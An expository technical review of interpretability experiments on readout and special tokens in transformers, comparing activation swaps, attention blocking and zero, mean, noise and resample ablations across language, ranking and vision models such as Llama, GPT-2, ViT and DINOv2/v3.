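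The word vectors in SDXL-Turbo were poor by comparison. For 55% of the words and fixed phrases in the prompts, no single token could produce the thing that the word or phrase named. The figure was 11% for FLUX, whose main encoder, T5, reads in both directions. In FLUX, one or two tokens usually held the content of a phrase, and they were not always the obvious ones. The fragment "lic" could produce a pelican while "pe" and "an" could not, and "Gate" was enough for "San Francisco's Golden Gate Bridge". Removing the tokens that failed this test did not reduce the share of pictures that matched their prompts, which rose from 83.5% to 87.0%.

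Kaplan and colleagues found no comparable concentration at the end in Sana, a generator whose encoder is the left-to-right language model Gemma, so left-to-right encoding does not always make EOS important. CLIP, by contrast, is trained by comparing pictures with the EOS vector, which rewards the encoder for putting a summary there. Similarly, among the text rankers, information moved to [CLS] only in the model that took its score from there. Attention allows a network to gather a summary at one position, but training seems to determine whether it does.

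### Relevance judgments at the last position

A decoder model that answers a question with its next token has a single readout position, the last one, so the open question is how early the relevant information arrives there.

Liu, Mao and Wen (2025), in *How do Large Language Models Understand Relevance?*, asked the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether a document answered a query, "yes" or "no". They paired each of 100 queries with a relevant document and an irrelevant one, cut to the same length. They then copied activations from the run with the relevant document into the run with the irrelevant one, separately for the document, query, instruction and last-token positions. They measured what share of the gap between the two runs' logit differences each swap closed.

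In deeper layers, the effect came from positions later in the prompt. It came mostly from the document in the early layers and from the query and instruction in the middle layers. From about layer 15 (numbered from 0), swaps at all of those positions had almost no effect, while the last position began to matter. Copying only the attention output at the last position in layer 15 closed 35% of the gap. The progression was much the same in two other models of similar size, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, and with a prompt that asked the model to compare two documents.

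Each swap replaced only what one attention step or MLP added to the residual stream, so the results don't show that the document stops mattering after layer 15. A swap at the document in layer 20, for example, leaves in place everything that layers 0 to 19 wrote there, and a later head at the last position could still read it. The absence of an effect shows that the new additions are unimportant. To show that the old content is too, one would have to swap the whole residual stream at the document or stop the last position from reading it.

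Two attention heads stood out at the last position, head 4 in layer 15 and head 1 in layer 31, the final layer. When Liu and colleagues multiplied the layer-31 head's output by the model's output matrix, "yes" or "no" had the highest score. The layer-15 head's output gave no readable answer. It may produce something that later layers turn into a word, so the information that decides an answer can reach the readout position well before the answer itself does.

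They then replaced the outputs of selected heads with averages, each taken over one relevant and one irrelevant document for the same query. Averaging keeps what the two cases share but obscures how they differ.

| Heads overwritten | F1, one document | F1, two documents compared |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| 80 at random | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Top 20 at the document | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Top 20 at the query | 0.81 | 0.81 |
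| Top 20 at the instruction | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Top 20 at the last position | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| All four groups of 20 | 0.47 | 0.50 |

The last position is clearly the most vulnerable, with an F1 score not far above the 0.5 that Liu and colleagues give for guessing. This is partly because attention heads at that position are the only route from the document to the answer, whereas information at the document positions can exist in many places. Losing 20 heads at the document positions has almost no effect because other components hold the same information, as Liu and colleagues also suggest. The table shows where the route is narrow, but it does not establish that the model judges relevance at the last position, and the earlier swaps suggest that much of the processing happens before the information gets there.

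### Heads that deliver a shortcut

In a more targeted study, *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) traced one piece of information to the last position. They trained GPT-2 to classify film reviews as positive or negative and read the answer from the last token of a prompt ending in "LABEL:". They planted a shortcut in about 0.3% of the training reviews by inserting one actor's name only in positive reviews and another's (the "bad" actor) only in negative ones. The model learned to use the shortcut, and its accuracy on positive test reviews fell from 84.1% with the original names to 54.3% with the "bad" actor's name.

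The researchers traced how the name affected the answer by using path patching between reviews containing the bad actor and copies with a random name of the same length. Three heads had the largest direct effect on the label: head 2 in layer 11, the last layer, and heads 6 and 10 in layer 10. The layer 11 head, the most important of the three, attended more to the actor's name than to a random one and wrote a vector that favoured the matching label. Working backwards, the researchers found that the heads depended on MLPs, especially the one in the first layer. They propose that this early MLP looks up what the model has learned about the name, and the heads then carry the result to the last position.

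Eshuijs and colleagues tested how much of the shortcut this circuit explains by running the reviews with random names and inserting only the circuit's activations from the bad actor's run. On positive reviews, the bad actor's name lowered accuracy by 19.5 percentage points, and the circuit's activations alone lowered it by 11.0. On negative reviews, where the name helps, it raised accuracy by 16.6 points, and the circuit's activations alone raised it by 11.4. They report that the circuit restored 57% of the effect on positive reviews and 69% on negative ones.

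Those are substantial shares for three heads and one MLP, and changing answers is a harder test than shifting a logit. Between a third and nearly half of the effect still comes through other routes, which might include weaker heads and the later MLPs that the search also picked out.

Eshuijs and colleagues describe the heads as making a premature decision, before the model has processed the whole review. That description fits the name's position, which cannot draw on anything after it, better than it fits the last position. By layer 10, the last position has been able to attend to the entire review for ten layers, and the shortcut adds one more contribution to a sum. A strong contribution can overturn the others, but it does not stop the model from processing the review.

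### A swap that changed nothing

Bianco and Shiller (2026), in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, found a much weaker result at the last position of Gemma-2-9B-it. The model plays a game in which it chooses 1, 2 or 3 and earns that many points. Some prompts add that choosing 3 brings a feeling of pain, and others attach pleasure to a choice. Before any intervention, the logit of "2" minus the logit of "3", which the researchers call the margin, was 1.25.

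Linear probes on the last position separated pain prompts from pleasure prompts perfectly, starting in the first layers. Overwriting the whole vector at that position after layer 15 with the average vector for either pain prompts or pleasure prompts left the margin at exactly 1.25. Ablating only the part of the vector along the direction from the pain average to the pleasure average lowered the margin to 1.125.

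Such round numbers suggest limited numerical precision. Bianco and Shiller do not state their number format, but every margin they report is a multiple of 1/32, allowing for rounding in print. Between 16 and 32, the common 16-bit format bfloat16 stores numbers only in steps of 0.125. If the logits were in that range, the ablation's whole effect could be a single rounding step, and rounding could have erased a smaller effect of the swap. But rounding can't hide a large effect. In the same set-up, the researchers measured a shift of almost 50 when they pushed the vector hard along the direction that separates "2" from "3" in the output matrix.

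The choice of swap is a better explanation. Bianco and Shiller warn that the result depends heavily on which vector one copies in, and they recommend matched pairs of pain and pleasure prompts. But in their preliminary test with pain and pleasure rated on a numerical scale, the model chose 2 in 99.2% of pain trials and 97.8% of pleasure trials. Exchanging two vectors that lead to the same output should change nothing, even if the output depends heavily on them. The lowest and highest margins after the swap were also both 1.25, which suggests that the prompts did not differ to begin with. Only pleasure described in words gave a clear contrast, with the model choosing 3 in 99.3% of trials.

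Depth may matter as well. The researchers call the swap site "late", but it is late only among the 16 layers they examined. Gemma-2-9B has 42 layers, and in the 26 after the swap, the last position could read "pain" or "pleasure" again from the original prompt. In Llama, the last position began to matter only about halfway through the network, which is deeper than layer 15 of 42. This comparison is loose because the models and tasks differ.

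Rounding could account for the 0.125, and the zero most likely occurred because the swap had nothing to transfer. Bianco and Shiller suggest that the decision is spread over many components. That may well be true, but a null result of this kind would look the same if it were not.

### Embedding models and reward models

None of these experiments tests an embedding model on its usual task of comparing texts, or a reward model, which scores a language model's answers and often reads the score from the last token. The contrast between CLIP and Gemma gives some reason to expect a concentrated summary at EOS in embedding models, since their training also rewards a good vector there. But the experiments don't show whether that summary would form at the same depth as in Llama or cover the whole text equally well.

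A swap could test the known concern that EOS depends too heavily on the end of a text. An experimenter could exchange the EOS vectors of two long documents with the same ending and different beginnings, repeating this at each layer to find where the embedding starts to follow the exchanged vector. The same test on pairs with the same beginning and different endings would provide a comparison. If information from the beginning reached EOS only weakly, swaps between documents with the same ending would change the embedding little at any layer.

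Swapping the final-layer EOS vector normally replaces the whole embedding, but in *Causal2Vec* it would leave part of the original text's representation in place. A small two-way encoder first compresses the text into one vector, which the embedding model receives near the front of its input. The final embedding joins that position's final-layer vector to the EOS vector, much like joining a [CLS] vector to a patch average. Unlike the start token in Stable Diffusion, the position near the front can contain information about the text, because it receives the encoder's summary.

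## Blocking attention to and from the classification token

After a swap changes the vector at a position, later layers can still bring in information from the original input, which made several of the weak results above hard to interpret. Attention blocking removes connections between positions instead of replacing vectors.

Blocking attention from [CLS] to other tokens removes entries from the [CLS] row of the attention matrix. This tests where the content of [CLS] comes from and in which layers it arrives. Blocking attention from other tokens to [CLS] removes entries from the [CLS] column and tests whether those tokens receive information from [CLS]. This second block can change the answer only if the other tokens normally pass information back to [CLS] in later layers. In a left-to-right model whose answer comes from the last position, only the first block is possible.

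### Three ways to cut a connection

Suppose that position $i$ should no longer read position $k$. Let $s_{ij}$ be the scores that the softmax turns into the attention weights $A_{ij}$.

The first method, masking, sets $s_{ik}$ to minus infinity before the softmax. The weight on $k$ becomes zero and the others grow until they add up to 1 again:

$$A'_{ij} = \frac{A_{ij}}{1 - A_{ik}}, \qquad r'_i = \frac{1}{1 - A_{ik}} \sum_{j \neq k} A_{ij} v_j$$

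The second method sets $A_{ik}$ to zero after the softmax and leaves the other weights as they were. They now add up to less than 1:

$$r'_i = \sum_{j \neq k} A_{ij} v_j$$

The third method sets the value vector $v_k$ to zero and leaves all the weights unchanged. At position $i$ this gives the same sum as the second method. But zeroing a weight cuts only one connection, while zeroing $v_k$ for the whole layer stops every position from receiving information from $k$.

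The masked output is therefore the zeroed output multiplied by $1/(1 - A_{ik})$. In an invented example, [CLS] gives weight 0.6 to [SEP], 0.3 to "dreadful" and 0.1 to "film". For simplicity, each value vector is a single number measuring evidence for a negative review: 0 for [SEP], 4 for "dreadful" and 1 for "film".

| Blocked source | Method | Weights on [SEP], "dreadful", "film" | What [CLS] receives |
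|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 1.30 |
| [SEP] | masking | 0, 0.75, 0.25 | 3.25 |
| [SEP] | zeroing the weight or value | 0, 0.3, 0.1 (weight zeroed) | 1.30 |
| "dreadful" | masking | 0.86, 0, 0.14 | 0.14 |
| "dreadful" | zeroing the weight or value | 0.6, 0, 0.1 (weight zeroed) | 0.10 |

Masking and zeroing give nearly the same result for "dreadful" but not for [SEP]. The separator supplies nothing, yet masking it makes the head's output two and a half times as large, because its attention weight moves to the words. An experimenter who masks an attention sink may therefore see a large effect and wrongly conclude that the sink held information. Zeroing avoids this problem, but if the blocked token does supply something, the head's output becomes weaker than what the network normally receives. Running both methods would show whether a result depends on the choice of method.

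*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) introduced value zeroing to measure how much one token's representation depends on another token. The method sets $v_k$ to zero while the layer computes position $i$, then takes the cosine distance between the layer's original and new outputs at $i$. It leaves token $k$'s key and query unchanged, since deleting the token's whole vector would also alter the attention pattern that the method is supposed to examine. Token $k$ also keeps its residual stream, whereas Parodi and colleagues overwrote [CLS] with zeros in their experiment. The score measures the change in one layer's output, so it doesn't show whether the model's answer would change.

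### Windows of layers and indirect routes

Much of the later work follows *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), in which Geva, Bastings and colleagues called their version of masking "attention knockout". They gave GPT-2 and GPT-J about 1,200 prompts each that the model completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by". They then stopped the last position from attending to either the subject ("Beats Music") or the rest of the prompt. They blocked attention across a window of neighbouring layers at a time, nine in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J.

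Blocking attention from the last position to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35–45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. The last position therefore seems to collect the relation ("is owned by") first and the subject afterwards.

Blocking attention removes only the direct connection between two positions. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026), a study of vision-language models, blocks the final token's attention to the question in every text layer. It explains that information about the question still reaches the final token through other tokens that attend to the question. The experiment therefore measures what the direct connection adds to these indirect routes. A block also leaves intact any information the position collected in earlier layers, which remains in its residual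 stream.

### Isolating [CLS] until the last layer

In *What Do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) blocked attention both to and from [CLS] in the first 11 layers of a 12-layer ViT-B/16 by leaving the token out of those layers. They inserted a [CLS] vector at layer 12, where it could attend to the patches. On ImageNet, top-1 accuracy was 78.61%, compared with 84.20% for the unmodified network, and top-5 accuracy was 94.18%, compared with 97.16%.

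The inserted vector was the same for every image. Ghiasi and colleagues obtained it by running the network on [CLS] alone, with no patches. Masking all connections between [CLS] and the patches in the first 11 layers would produce the same vector, because [CLS] would then attend only to itself. The vector contains no information about the image, so everything specific to the image had to reach [CLS] in the last attention step.

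This is strong evidence that the patches contain nearly all the information needed for the answer by the end of layer 11, and that a single attention step can collect it. Ghiasi and colleagues also conclude that [CLS] gathers global information mostly in the last layer. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because [CLS] might normally gather the same information earlier, in parallel with the patches. Vilas and colleagues found that the correct class ranked progressively higher at [CLS] over the layers of several ViTs, which suggests that the information builds up more gradually. A complementary experiment would let [CLS] attend to the patches normally through layer 11, then block that attention in layer 12. If accuracy stayed about the same, [CLS] would already have enough information by the end of layer 11, and [CLS] and the patches would each be sufficient on their own.

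The remaining loss of 5.59 percentage points has at least three possible causes:

- [CLS] normally collects something in the first 11 layers that it cannot recover in one step.
- The patches normally read something useful from [CLS].
- The network is in a state it never met in training. Its last layer receives a [CLS] vector with no trace of the image, and [CLS] computes the same query for every image when it chooses which patches to read.

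Blocking one direction at a time would help separate the first two. Networks trained with [CLS] isolated from the start provide some evidence on the third. Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers*, tested a design called CaiT, in which the patches first go through all the ordinary layers by themselves. The model then adds [CLS], which reads the patches in two extra layers. They trained large ViTs without labels, using the DINOv2 method, and fitted a linear classifier to the result.

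| Training set-up | [CLS] present throughout | [CLS] added at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Standard attention | 85.3% | 84.0% |
| With attention bias | 85.4% | 85.2% |

The attention bias is a set of learned keys and values in each head, which reduces the abnormally large patch vectors that such models develop. With this bias, isolating [CLS] barely reduced performance. Much of the loss in the earlier experiment may therefore come from isolating [CLS] in a network that was not trained that way. The comparison is loose because the models differ in size and training, and CaiT lets [CLS] read from the patches in two layers instead of one. The bias may also help by absorbing surplus attention when [CLS] is absent, but Marouani and colleagues did not test this.

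This seems to conflict with a result in *Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains* by Erel, Dünkel and colleagues (2025), where masking [CLS] caused an extreme drop in accuracy, for which they give no figure. They therefore left [CLS] out of their test, in which they ranked tokens by importance in several families of image models and masked the top-ranked ones.

Masking versus zeroing can't explain the difference, because leaving a token out of a layer affects the other tokens' weights in the same way as masking it. But Erel and colleagues masked whole columns, and the [CLS] column includes [CLS]'s attention to itself. If [CLS] normally puts 0.9 of its attention on itself in some head, masking the column makes its weights on the patches ten times as large. Repeated over many heads and layers, this could ruin the readout vector even if no patch depended on [CLS]. Ghiasi and colleagues avoided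 this by keeping [CLS] separate from the patches until the end. The models also differ, so the result for one ViT-B/16 may not hold for others.

### Whether the patches need [CLS]

The final patch vectors can also contain the information needed to classify an image. Ghiasi and colleagues took the classifier trained on [CLS] and applied it, unchanged, to the final vector of one patch at a time in the normal network. It classified 75.75% of images correctly on average across the patches, and 80.16% at the best position. They infer that the last layer spreads roughly the same information to every token, much as average pooling would.

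In a normal run, however, the patches can also attend to [CLS], so they might have copied the class from it. An experiment by Vilas and colleagues on a ViT-B/32 makes this unlikely. They measured class identifiability, the share of patches whose final vectors rank the correct class first. It was 60.73% in the normal network and did not change when they removed the attention weights between the patches and [CLS]. When they instead set the weights from each patch to all other patches to zero, it fell to 0.12%, close to the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes.

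With 49 patches and [CLS], each patch can read 50 positions. The first cut removes only [CLS], while the second removes the other 48 patches. The collapse after the second cut is not surprising and may partly reflect damage to the network, so it is less informative than the finding that losing [CLS] did no harm.

Together, the cuts test the claim by Tong and colleagues that [CLS] relays information between patches. When the connections among patches were cut, information could still travel from one patch to another through [CLS], but the patches did not gain class information this way. Cutting the relay while leaving the direct connections intact caused no measurable loss of class information in the patches. These results suggest that recognizing the class does not require the relay, at least in this model. [CLS] could still relay information that this measure does not detect, such as the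 layout of the scene.

Vilas and colleagues measured how well the class could be identified from the patches, not how accurately the model classified images from [CLS]. Blocking attention could change the model's answer without affecting identifiability, or destroy identifiability without ruining the answer if [CLS] combined evidence from patches that could not identify the class individually. Their experiment therefore does not show which of the three causes explains the loss when [CLS] is isolated.

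### Late delivery in text rankers

In *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?*, Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention connections that three text-ranking models could do without. They divided each input into [CLS], the query, the document and the two separators, giving 25 possible directions of attention. They trained masks to block as much attention as possible, in all layers at once, while preserving the model's predictions. On ten datasets, the masks lowered a standard 0-to-1 measure of ranking quality by at most 0.03.

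The connections that stayed open suggest that the query and document exchange information through the early and middle layers, and that the results collect at the query's words and pass to [CLS] near the end. In MiniLM, which has 12 layers, this last step took about three layers and drew mostly on the query. The two BERT models needed more layers and also drew on the document. This sequence agrees with Lu and colleagues, who traced an added query term through the query's words to [CLS] in the second-to-last layer of a MiniLM ranker.

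Training the masks to close connections may exaggerate how late [CLS] receives its information. If [CLS] normally receives the same evidence in layers 6 to 11, a mask can close the early connections and keep only the last few without harming the predictions. The open connections are therefore one sufficient set, and the intact model may use more. The masks were also hard to train for the largest model, so its pattern is less certain.

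### A controlled block at the readout positions

*Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026), the most detailed attention-blocking study of readout positions, examines Laya, a 28-layer encoder that chooses among listed options. Each option has a name and a description, such as "billing" followed by a sentence about which messages belong there. Laya reads each option's score at a marker token placed before the option, and does not use [CLS] for its answer.

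Khan and colleagues moved every name to another option's description and counted how often the model chose the option with the correct name instead of the one with the correct description. A fine-tuned version followed the name on 66.9% of 320 questions. When they masked the attention from each marker to its own option's name in layers 14 to 17 (numbered from 0), that share fell to 16.2%.

As controls, they masked other connections in the same layers. The first two columns below cover 160 questions whose option sets they had not used to choose components. The last column covers all 320 questions with the names in their original places.

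| What the markers cannot read | Follows the name | Follows the description | Accuracy with original names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing blocked | 75.0% | 23.1% | 90.3% |
| Their own option's name | 19.4% | 77.5% | 90.0% |
| Their own option's description | 90.6% | 3.8% | 88.4% |
| The other options | 71.9% | 25.0% | 90.3% |
| The question | 75.0% | 23.1% | 90.9% |
| The text to be judged | 76.2% | 21.9% | 90.3% |

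General damage to the model can't easily explain these results, because blocking the name made the model choose the correct description far more often, while blocking the description had the opposite effect. The increase in the other attention weights probably doesn't explain them either. In the layers where markers attend most to their own names, the names receive 12.3% of the attention on average. Masking a weight of that size multiplies the others by only 1.14, although the factor is about 4 in the one head that gives the name 74.8%.

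Khan and colleagues identified the same layers with swaps, copying vectors from runs with the original names into runs with the moved names. On the questions used to choose components, restoring the markers closed 4% of the gap after layer 12, 41% after layer 15 and 90% after layer 16. Restoring the name tokens closed 93%, 90% and 56% after the same layers. Restoring the markers before they receive information from the names has little effect, because they then receive it from the moved names. Huang and Chang suggested the same explanation for their failed swaps in the counting model, and Khan and colleagues' blocking experiment supports it.

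Attention maps were only a rough guide to these effects. Across 13 overlapping windows of layers, attention from markers to names had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the effect of blocking it. Across the 448 heads, attention to the name had a correlation of 0.01 with the effect of replacing the head's output with its average.

If blocking a direct connection has no effect, the answer may still depend on the source through indirect routes, as the last row of the table also illustrates. Accuracy with the original names stayed at 90.3% even when attention from the markers to the text was blocked in all 28 layers. The model can hardly sort a message without using its content, so that content must have reached the markers some other way. Other tokens could have passed it on, and two further layers after the encoder mix all the positions again.

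Khan and colleagues also studied versions of the model trained partly on examples with changed names. One of these versions followed a moved name on only 11.2% of the questions, so it seemed to have stopped using names. But when they blocked the markers from attending to the descriptions, these versions followed the name on 56–58% of the questions. The markers were still attending to the names, but the descriptions had been outweighing them.

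## Replacing special tokens with zeros, averages, noise or other inputs' values

Unlike attention blocking, ablation lets other positions keep attending to a token. It replaces the token's vector, so the result depends on the replacement. In one image model, overwriting the register tokens with zeros cut classification accuracy by more than half, while overwriting them with dataset averages had no effect, even though neither replacement contains information about the input.

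### What each replacement removes

Let $a(x)$ be the vector at some position and layer when the network processes input $x$. It can be split into two parts:

$$a(x) = m + d(x)$$

Here $m$ is the average of the vector over a dataset, and $d(x)$ is the deviation from that average for input $x$. All the information about the input is in $d(x)$, because $m$ is the same for every input.

| Ablation | Replacement for $a(x)$ | Usual part $m$ | Input-specific part $d(x)$ |
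|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | removed | removed |
| Mean | $m$ | kept | removed |
| Matched noise | $m$ plus random noise with the usual spread | kept | random |
| Resample, or shuffle | $a(x') = m + d(x')$ for another input $x'$ | kept | from the wrong input |

Suppose one component of a register's vector is 9, 10 and 11 on three images. Mean ablation sets it to 10 on all of them, matched noise gives values scattered around 10, and a shuffle gives each image one of the three values at random. Zero ablation sets it to 0, far from the values later layers normally receive.

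Zero ablation therefore tests both whether the network needs a vector of the usual kind at that position (presence) and whether it needs the information about this particular input (content). The other three ablations keep a vector of the usual kind there, so they test only content. If zeros do damage and averages do not, the network needs the token's presence but not its content. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a study of components in language models, used zeros for its main experiments but repeated them with averages, noting that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a model.

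Averaging can also produce a value that never occurs. For example, a component that is always either −1 or 1 has an average of 0. Shuffling gives the token a real vector from another image, but that vector may be inconsistent with everything else the network has computed about the current image.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can do harm: deletion, which removes information the network would have used, and spoofing, which inserts information that misleads later layers because it fits a different input or no input at all. Only the harm from deletion measures how much the network relies on the original content. Any replacement chosen independently of the input deletes all of that content, so differences in harm between such replacements must come from spoofing. Adding noise to the original vector preserves part of the content.

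Li and Janson therefore propose optimal ablation, which uses the constant vector that does the least damage on average. No other replacement that is independent of the input can do less, because a random replacement is a mixture of constant vectors, and its average damage can't be lower than that of the least damaging vector in it.

The comparison used GPT-2 small and sentences in which the model has to work out which of two people receives an object. For the median attention head or MLP, optimal ablation did only 11.1% as much damage as zeros, 33.0% as much as averages and 17.7% as much as resampling. Even with averages, then, most of a typical component's apparent importance came from the replacement value. Resampling did more damage than averaging, perhaps because a wrong name misleads the model more than a missing one.

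### Overwriting registers in DINOv2 and DINOv3

Parodi and colleagues applied several of these replacements to special tokens in image models. They compared DINOv2 without registers, DINOv2 with four registers, and DINOv3, a later model that also has four. They tested each in two sizes, 21 million and 86 million parameters, both with 12 layers. They overwrote the chosen tokens after every layer, so the registers could not build up information about the current image.

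They tested the resulting vectors on four tasks:

- Classification used a linear classifier to sort 10,000 ImageNet test images into 1,000 classes.
- Retrieval required finding the other altered version of the same photograph among 2,000 images.
- Correspondence required matching each patch in one version of a photograph to the same place in another, by finding the most similar patch vector.
- Segmentation used a linear classifier on each patch to label the object there, scored by how well the labelled regions overlapped the true ones.

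The averages came from 5,000 ImageNet images, with a separate average for each layer. The noise had the same mean and variance as the real vectors in each component. For the shuffle, the researchers exchanged registers between the images in a batch and drew a new arrangement at every layer. These are the results for the smaller models:

| Model | Registers | Classification (%) | Correspondence (%) | Segmentation (%) | Similarity of patches to normal |
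|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 with registers | intact | 67.3 | 69.1 | 71.3 | 1.000 |
| | zeros | 48.4 | 64.3 | 61.7 | 0.605 |
| | averages | 67.0 | 68.8 | 71.6 | 0.959 |
| | noise | 67.0 | 68.7 | 71.5 | 0.955 |
| | shuffled | 67.8 | 68.5 | 71.2 | 0.952 |
| DINOv3 | intact | 62.0 | 78.9 | 78.5 | 1.000 |
| | zeros | 25.4 | 57.8 | 47.6 | 0.584 |
| | averages | 62.1 | 78.8 | 78.6 | 0.999 |
| | noise | 62.0 | 78.7 | 78.6 | 0.998 |
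| | shuffled | 62.0 | 78.6 | 78.6 | 0.998 |

Zeroing DINOv3's registers lowered classification accuracy by 36.6 points and segmentation by 30.9 points. No other replacement lowered a score by as much as one point on any task in the table. The pattern was the same in the larger models. In the larger DINOv3, for example, classification accuracy fell from 73.3% to 36.8% with zeros but was 73.4% with each of the other replacements. Parodi and colleagues did not try the other replacements on retrieval, where zeroing DINOv2's registers lowered the score by only 0.6 points.

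The architecture does not imply any of these results. The tasks read [CLS] or the patches, so a register can affect them only through attention. The models evidently need something register-like to attend to, but on these tasks it does not have to come from the image being processed.

Parodi and colleagues do not say whether they fitted the linear classifiers to the normal vectors or refitted them to the altered ones. If they refitted them, the unchanged classification and segmentation scores would show only that the information was still recoverable. The correspondence test has no trained classifier, so it avoids this problem, and its scores were just as stable.

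The last column of the table gives the average cosine similarity between each patch's final vector and the same patch's vector in a normal run. Parodi and colleagues use it to argue that the gentler replacements did alter the network's internal state. That is reasonable for DINOv2, where a similarity of 0.95 corresponds to an angle of about 18 degrees. In DINOv3 the patch vectors moved by less than 4 degrees, which shows that the patches take very little image-specific information from the registers. The DINOv3 result is therefore weak evidence that the tasks can tolerate a change in internal state.

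The attention weights changed in a similar way. The researchers measured how far the weights departed from normal using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. In DINOv3's last layer, it was 0.177 when the registers were replaced with zeros and 0.001 when they were replaced with averages. In DINOv2 with registers, the figures were 0.144 and 0.005. With zeros, the divergence started at 0 in the first layer and grew through the network.

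As a control, they zeroed four randomly chosen patches instead of the four registers. Classification fell by at most 1 point in the smaller models and 2.3 points in the larger ones, so the damage depends on which tokens are zeroed. But the comparison is uneven, because [CLS] gives 29.1% of its attention to the registers in the last layer of the smaller DINOv3, and four random patches out of 196 would normally receive far less. A fairer control would zero four patches that receive as much attention as the registers.

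Even with that caveat, the result is strong evidence that the network can do these tasks without the registers' content, but weaker evidence that it doesn't use that content. In a normal run, [CLS] might get information from a register that it could get equally well from the patches, and averaging the register would then do no harm. Individual registers do contain class information, since Parodi and colleagues could decode it from them.

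### A constant in place of a register

If a model needs only a register's presence, a single fixed vector should be able to replace it for every image. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, using a CLIP image encoder that has no registers. In such models, a few patches, usually in plain background areas, develop extremely large vectors and receive much of the attention. They traced these vectors to a small number of units in the early MLPs.

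Setting ten of those units to zero removed the large vectors, and accuracy on ImageNet fell from 71.3% to 55.6%. The researchers then gave every attention head one extra key and value, both constants averaged over 1,000 images from a run in which they had moved the large activations into an added token. Accuracy returned to 71.3%. The constants contain nothing about the current image, so the 15.7-point loss cannot have come from missing image content.

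The large vectors do contain such content. In a version of DINOv2 without registers, a linear classifier trained on one of these patches identified the ImageNet class 84.5% of the time, compared with 85.6% for [CLS] and 73.3% for a patch in the centre of the image. The restored accuracy in CLIP suggests that classification doesn't depend on the class information in these patches, although the probe alone would suggest that they are a second store for the model's decision. The two results come from different models, however.

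The role is also not tied to one particular token. Lu, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Artifacts and Attention Sinks*, masked the patch that attracted the most attention in a larger CLIP encoder, and another patch developed a large vector and took its place. When they masked that one too, a third replaced it. The registers in Parodi and colleagues' larger DINOv3 seem able to substitute for one another in a similar way. Zeroing one register at a time lowered classification accuracy by 0.9 to 1.7 points, which adds up to 5.2 points over the four registers, but zeroing all four at once lowered it by 36.5 points. The model apparently has enough to attend to as long as some registers remain intact. An experimenter who zeroed only single registers would therefore conclude that none of them matters much.

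### A reader that does use the content

Whether a token's content matters also depends on which component uses it. In *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details*, Drexlin, Hense and Dippel (2026) trained a decoder to reconstruct photographs from the patches and registers of the larger DINOv2 with registers, one of the models Parodi and colleagues tested. They then kept the trained decoder and the patches fixed and changed only the registers, using 50,000 ImageNet images.

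| Registers given to the decoder | Error in average colour | Remaining pixel error |
|---|---|---|
| The image's own | 0.57 | 12.77 |
| Predicted from the image's patches | 1.64 | 13.01 |
| Average over the training images | 4.51 | 13.54 |
| Predicted from another image's patches | 6.25 | 13.87 |

(Errors are mean squared errors, multiplied by 1,000.)

With averaged registers, the error in a picture's average colour was eight times as large as normal, and with another image's registers it was eleven times as large. The same model's registers therefore contain information that clearly affects reconstruction but not classification. Parodi and colleagues changed the registers inside the encoder, while Drexlin and colleagues changed them at its output. The reconstruction result therefore shows that the registers hold useful information about colour, but not that the encoder uses it.

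A mean ablation measures what a trained network has come to rely on, which can be much more than the task requires. Replacing the registers with their average raised the decoder's total pixel error by about 35%, but this does not show that a decoder needs registers. A decoder trained from the start on patches alone had an error only about 3% higher than one trained with both. Most of the missing information was evidently available from the patches, and the decoder trained with both had learned to take it from the registers because they were available.

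Averaging and shuffling can also give different results. For reconstruction, another image's registers did more harm than the average, as we would expect if a night scene's registers make a beach too dark. The order was reversed when Drexlin and colleagues decoded pictures from an image generator. These pictures have no original to match, so they scored them with FID, which measures how far a whole set of pictures differs from a set of real photographs (lower means more alike). FID was 1.66 with registers predicted for each picture, 1.80 with registers from another picture of the same class, and 2.32 with the average. A likely reason is that averaged registers make all the pictures more alike, which raises FID, while shuffling keeps the variety.

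Drexlin and colleagues conclude that registers may be dispensable for classification but not in general. Their data support this if "registers" means the registers' content, but zeroing the registers would still ruin classification.

### Overwriting [CLS]

Parodi and colleagues also overwrote [CLS] with zeros and with averages. Classification had to fall to chance because the classifier reads [CLS], and zeroing the token reduced retrieval to 0.1% for the same reason. An informative classification test would stop overwriting [CLS] before the last layer so that it could collect information from the patches again. Ghiasi and colleagues did roughly this with another ViT. They kept [CLS] constant until the last layer, and the model lost only 5.6 points.

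Correspondence and segmentation are more revealing because they read only the patches. [CLS] can affect them only if the patches attend to it in an earlier layer. The smaller models gave these results:

| Model | Segmentation, normal (%) | Segmentation, [CLS] zeroed (%) | Correspondence, normal (%) | Correspondence, [CLS] zeroed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 70.8 | 33.7 | 72.0 | 56.1 |
| DINOv2 with registers | 71.3 | 70.7 | 69.1 | 68.3 |
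| DINOv3 | 78.5 | 78.5 | 78.9 | 78.2 |

Zeroing [CLS] lowered segmentation performance by 37.1 points in DINOv2 without registers, but by less than one point in the version with registers. In a harder matching test on pairs of different photographs, accuracy fell from 38.5% to 15.6% without registers and from 35.7% to 35.2% with them. In the larger DINOv2 without registers, segmentation performance fell by 25.9 points.

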